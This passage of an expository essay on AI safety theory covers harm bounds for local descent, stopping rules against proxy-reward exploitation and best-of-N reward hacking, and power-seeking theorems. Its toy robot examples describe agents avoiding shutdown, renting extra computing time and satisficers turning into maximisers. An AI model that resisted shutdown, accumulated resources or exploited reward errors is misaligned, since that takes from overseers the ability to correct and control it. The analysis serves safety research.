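Descent breaks this bound because it changes the samples. In the double valley, suppose the trusted distribution is uniform between −2 and 2. A sample from it has a 0.05% chance of falling within 0.001 of the global minimum at −1.04. Descent from a random start ends in that region 52% of the time, about 1,000 times as often. If candidates there cause a harm of 1,000 and all others are harmless, descent raises expected harm from 0.5 to 520.

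A region a tenth as wide would make the factor ten times as large, so the factor has no upper limit. Carey states the general result that, for continuous actions, any strategy that settles on a single action can do arbitrarily badly, because the trusted distribution gave that action a probability of zero. This remains true if the objective includes a penalty for unusual actions, since the agent still settles on a single action.

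Starting from trusted behaviour is therefore not enough to bound the harm, however weak the search is. A designer could use a quantilizer to choose among trusted plans without descent, but would lose the improvements that descent makes to each plan.

### Stopping early under a proxy

Another deliberate limit is to stop the search before it exploits errors in the objective. In 2023 Jacek Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule for reinforcement learning. They describe a policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. The possible policies then form a region with flat sides, and a reward function corresponds to a direction in that region.

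Suppose the designers know only that the direction of the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy reward they are using. A step at an angle φ to the proxy is then at an angle of at most φ + θ to the true reward. The true reward is sure to rise while this sum is below 90°, so the agent stops when the sum reaches 90°.

For example, let the proxy be x + 0.5y and the true reward x − 0.5y, where x can't exceed 1 and y can't exceed 2. The angle between the two rewards is about 53°. Gradient ascent from zero goes straight to x = 1, y = 0.5, and the true reward rises to 0.75. To raise the proxy further, the search would have to move along the limit on x, at about 63° to the proxy. The two angles add up to 116°, so the rule stops the search there. If it continued to y = 2, the proxy would rise from 1.25 to 2, while the true reward would fall back to zero.

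This landscape has no bad local optima, so local search reaches the proxy's global maximum unless something stops it. All the safety therefore comes from the stopping rule. If the proxy had been exactly right, however, stopping would have lost 0.75 of reward. The rule also requires a trustworthy limit on θ, which may be hard to get for a learned objective.

Later work applies similar ideas to best-of-N selection. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the threshold beyond which stronger selection lowers the true reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses pessimism instead of a fixed stopping point, lowering the scores of unusual answers because the reward model is less reliable on them.

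Gui and colleagues use questions with known answers to choose a limit on N. On half the questions, they check whether the highest-scoring answers are correct less often than average. If so, they use that half to choose the limit and test it on the other half. In one experiment with maths problems, a reward model given only the answers performed best at 4 samples, and accuracy had fallen by about six percentage points by 256 samples. There was no significant drop when the researchers kept the usual question-and-answer format but masked the question, so a small change in the input can determine whether extra search does harm.

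A test with few samples can't show that a larger search will be safe. If the reward model is wrong only about the top 0.1% of answers, the mistake can change the average result by at most 3% of the range of rewards at 32 samples, but by up to 63% at 1,000. An agent can therefore pass every test with today's number of samples and fail after an upgrade that only increases that number.

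## Power-seeking without global optimality

Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any objective. AI safety researchers call these instrumental goals, and some expect capable agents to pursue them at people's expense. Local searchers would be safer if this behaviour were limited to ideal global optimisers. The best-known theorems on the subject originally assumed optimal agents, but later work dropped that assumption.

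### One outcome against three

Suppose a robot can either accept permanent shutdown or stay on and settle into a permanent job cooking, cleaning or gardening. The four final outcomes have energies of 0, 1, 2 and 3, in some order. Shutdown has the lowest energy in six of the 24 possible orders, so the ideal global optimiser accepts shutdown under those six objectives and stays on under the other 18.

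*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) develops theorems from this kind of counting. It measures a state's power by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If each final outcome has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down can expect 0.5, while an agent that stays on can expect 0.75 because it can pick the best of three outcomes.

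Turner and colleagues' main result compares sets of long-run outcomes open to an agent. Suppose we can relabel a small set of outcomes so that it becomes part of a larger one, as swapping the labels "shutdown" and "cooking" does here. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of reassigning its rewards to the states favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. An agent that shuts down usually can't reach any other outcome, while one that stays on can usually reach several, so they conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown.

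The theorem assumes a finite number of states, an agent that always observes which state it is in, and rewards that depend only on the state. It also assumes that the agent acts optimally, maximising its average reward in the long run.

Having more options isn't always enough for the theorem to apply. Suppose staying on leads only to a choice between two gambles, one with a 70% chance of cooking and a 30% chance of cleaning, and the other with those odds reversed. If two of the three outcomes (cooking, cleaning and shutdown) are worth 1 and the third is worth 0, shutdown is the best choice in two of the three possible arrangements, because it is certain. The theorem doesn't cover this case because relabelling the outcomes can't turn a certain outcome into a gamble.

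Optimal agents also don't always choose the action that leads to more power. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 0.75 and another to a state with 0.67. When rewards are random, the action that leads to less power is optimal twice as often, because seeking power can be a detour.

### Decisions that follow the objective

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that a retargetable decision procedure is enough for an agent to tend to seek power, even if the agent isn't optimal. In the robot's case, retargetable means that a fixed rearrangement of the energies, such as swapping those of shutdown and cooking, always turns an objective that makes shutdown more likely than staying on into one that makes staying on more likely.

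If n rearrangements do this and never produce the same objective, at least n times as many objectives favour staying on as favour shutdown. The robot has three such rearrangements, because shutdown can swap energies with any of the three jobs.

An agent that chooses from a Boltzmann distribution shows how this works without optimality. The table gives its probability of choosing shutdown:

| Energy of shutdown | Ideal global optimiser | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Random choice |
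|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 64% | 46% | 25% |
| 1 | 0% | 24% | 28% | 25% |
| 2 | 0% | 9% | 17% | 25% |
| 3 | 0% | 3% | 10% | 25% |
| Average | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

At temperature 1, the robot is more likely to shut down than to stay on under only six of the 24 objectives, those that give shutdown the lowest energy. At temperature 2, it is more likely to stay on under all 24.

The average is the same in every column because each outcome has each energy equally often across the objectives. A robot that optimises less well is therefore no more likely to shut down, averaged over these objectives. But a robot that ignores its objective and chooses at random also stays on 75% of the time, so the result reflects the number of outcomes more than any drive to survive.

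Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for agents that always choose the worst option, and for satisficers, which choose at random among options that are good enough. Their proof also covers best-of-k sampling and quantilizers, provided they sample evenly from all the options. A quantilizer based on human behaviour may act differently, because people don't choose evenly among their options. A procedure that always accepts shutdown, whatever its objective, isn't retargetable.

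### Does local descent follow its objective?

Turner and Tadepalli's most general theorem covers any procedure that chooses using only the expected utilities of its options. Run-time descent on an energy function also depends on the starting point and the barriers between plans, so it has to be checked separately. Turner and Tadepalli don't analyse this kind of descent, so applying their definition to it goes beyond their results.

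Some planners that use descent are clearly retargetable. Suppose a planner's energy is the distance between the predicted outcome and a goal, and this energy has a single valley, around whichever goal the user chooses. Descent then ends at the goal. If the user sets each of the robot's four outcomes as the goal in turn, the robot stays on for three of them, as it would with an ideal global optimiser.

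Barriers between valleys weaken this connection. Reversing the tilt of the double valley swaps the depths of its two sides, and the ideal global optimiser always switches sides. But if descent starts at a random point between −2 and 2, only about 4% of starting points lead to a different side than before. With five restarts, the agent finds the deeper side about 97% of the time under either tilt, so its choice mostly follows the objective.

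Now suppose each of the robot's four outcomes has its own valley, and the basins stay the same size whatever the energies are. If 90% of starting plans lie in the shutdown basin and the three jobs share the rest equally, a single descent ends in shutdown 90% of the time under every objective. This robot isn't retargetable. Restarts change that:

| Descent runs | Chance of shutdown, averaged over the 24 objectives |
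|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 100 | 26% |
| Ideal global optimiser | 25% |

Turner and Tadepalli expect the influence of random starting values to fade in methods that converge on an optimal policy, but a single descent would stay in its basin even if it ran for more steps.

An agent that ignores its objective isn't necessarily safe. If descent led to shutdown from only 1% of starting plans, an agent that ran it once would stay on 99% of the time under every objective, and restarts would make shutdown more likely. Warm starts, where each search begins from the current plan, could make a real robot tend to stay on in the same way. If it is busy cooking, its next search starts from a plan to keep cooking, and it may never consider shutting down.

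### Options the agent hasn't found

A short horizon can also hide the benefits of staying on. Suppose shutdown has energy 1, the three jobs have energies 0, 2 and 3, and the robot must first pass through a hallway with energy 2. If it plans one step ahead, it compares shutdown with the hallway and shuts down. If it plans two steps ahead, it finds the job with energy 0 and stays on. Turner and colleagues likewise find in their theory that when rewards are random and the agent cares only about the next state, an action that leads to more options is no more likely to be optimal.

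They also describe an agent that can't find all its options. Turning left leads to two outcomes that are easy to reach. Turning right leads to three, but reaching two of them requires finding one particular action among an astronomical number. An agent that explores at random will find only one outcome on the right, so going left gives it more power in practice. If all rankings of the outcomes are equally likely, it has a two-thirds chance of preferring left. Once it can find every outcome, it has a three-fifths chance of preferring right.

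Turner and Tadepalli make a similar argument about training, using the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of the rewards they consider, so changing the reward can't make it leave. They expect Go-Explore, which explores much better, to be highly retargetable. They speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable, but they support this with arguments about the game rather than measurements of trained agents.

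### Counting objectives

These theorems are about how many objectives lead to power-seeking, but designers don't choose objectives at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, though they add that it may be hard to specify an objective that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we can learn little about how an agent will behave by rearranging the values it assigns to its options. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, a trained agent that accepts shutdown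 may have been unlikely to end up with the opposite values.

Thorstad also proposes replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If four such states replaced the robot's single shutdown state, they would outnumber its three jobs, and four-sevenths of the rearranged objectives would favour Dreamland. If real agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy fix. If agents would instead recognise that its states are much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what they will do.

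This is a strong objection to treating the share of objectives as a probability. But it doesn't refute the narrower claim that an agent whose choices follow its objective will stay on if it finds a way to get a better result by doing so.

Staying on is also very different from taking power over humanity. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In the theorems, an agent gains power by becoming better able to achieve its goals, and those goals may be harmless. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

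*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) objects that the theorems assume a particular kind of goal, namely a discounted sum of rewards, and that they also make substantial assumptions about the agent's situation. It defines power in several more general ways and argues that each is useful for many goals, to different degrees. It also argues that such results are more likely to predict what AI agents do if they have the chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

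A further difficulty is that a reward changes a network during training but doesn't necessarily become the network's goal, as Turner and Tadepalli note. This matters less for a planner that descends an explicit energy function, because it does minimise that function. But if the planner learned its energy function, training determined which of many possible objectives it has, and the theorems don't model training.

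Turner later became more sceptical about some arguments for AI risk. His essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* argues that there is no good evidence that future language models will threaten humanity's existence if nobody directs them towards a large task. He still worries about people turning AI systems into agents and giving them large projects. A planner whose energy function describes such a project would be closer to one of these agents than to an undirected language model.

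### Do satisficers become maximisers?

A satisficer, an agent that settles for a good enough result, might still decide to become a maximiser. Stuart Armstrong made this argument in 2011, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. His example is a satisficer that aims for an expected total of nine paperclips, which it reaches once it is 90% sure that it has built ten. If it can change its own program, it can also reach the target by becoming a maximiser, because a maximiser should expect to make at least as many paperclips. If the best plan it can find as a satisficer has an expected total of eight, but it predicts that a maximiser would make a million, then becoming a maximiser is the only option it has found that meets its target.

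But if the satisficer already has a plan worth 9.5 paperclips, both options are good enough, and its design doesn't determine which it will choose. One reader saw this as the real problem with satisficers, and Armstrong wrote about their undefined behaviour in 2015.

Another reader pointed out that a satisficer could build a maximising helper instead of changing itself, and that the helper might carry on after the target had been met. Others preferred to define a satisficer as an agent whose utility stops rising at the target. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility function.

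Local descent has no such target, so a bad result doesn't make it look for a stronger optimiser. But it can still acquire resources if they come in small amounts. Suppose part of a robot's plan is c, the number of hours of extra computing time to rent for future searches, and the plan's energy is

10/(1 + c) + 0.1c

where the first term falls as the searches improve and the second is the rent. Descent from c = 0 increases c steadily until it reaches 9, and the energy falls from 10 to 1.9. There is no barrier, so the local searcher rents as much computing time as the ideal global optimiser would. It can then use that time for more restarts or a longer horizon, and find options that its earlier searches missed.

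Local search therefore prevents instrumental behaviour only where barriers or a limited horizon keep the agent from reaching it. A designer could start every search from a plan that accepts shutdown and check that descent stays in that plan's basin under many objectives. The designer would also have to keep the agent from increasing its own search budget.
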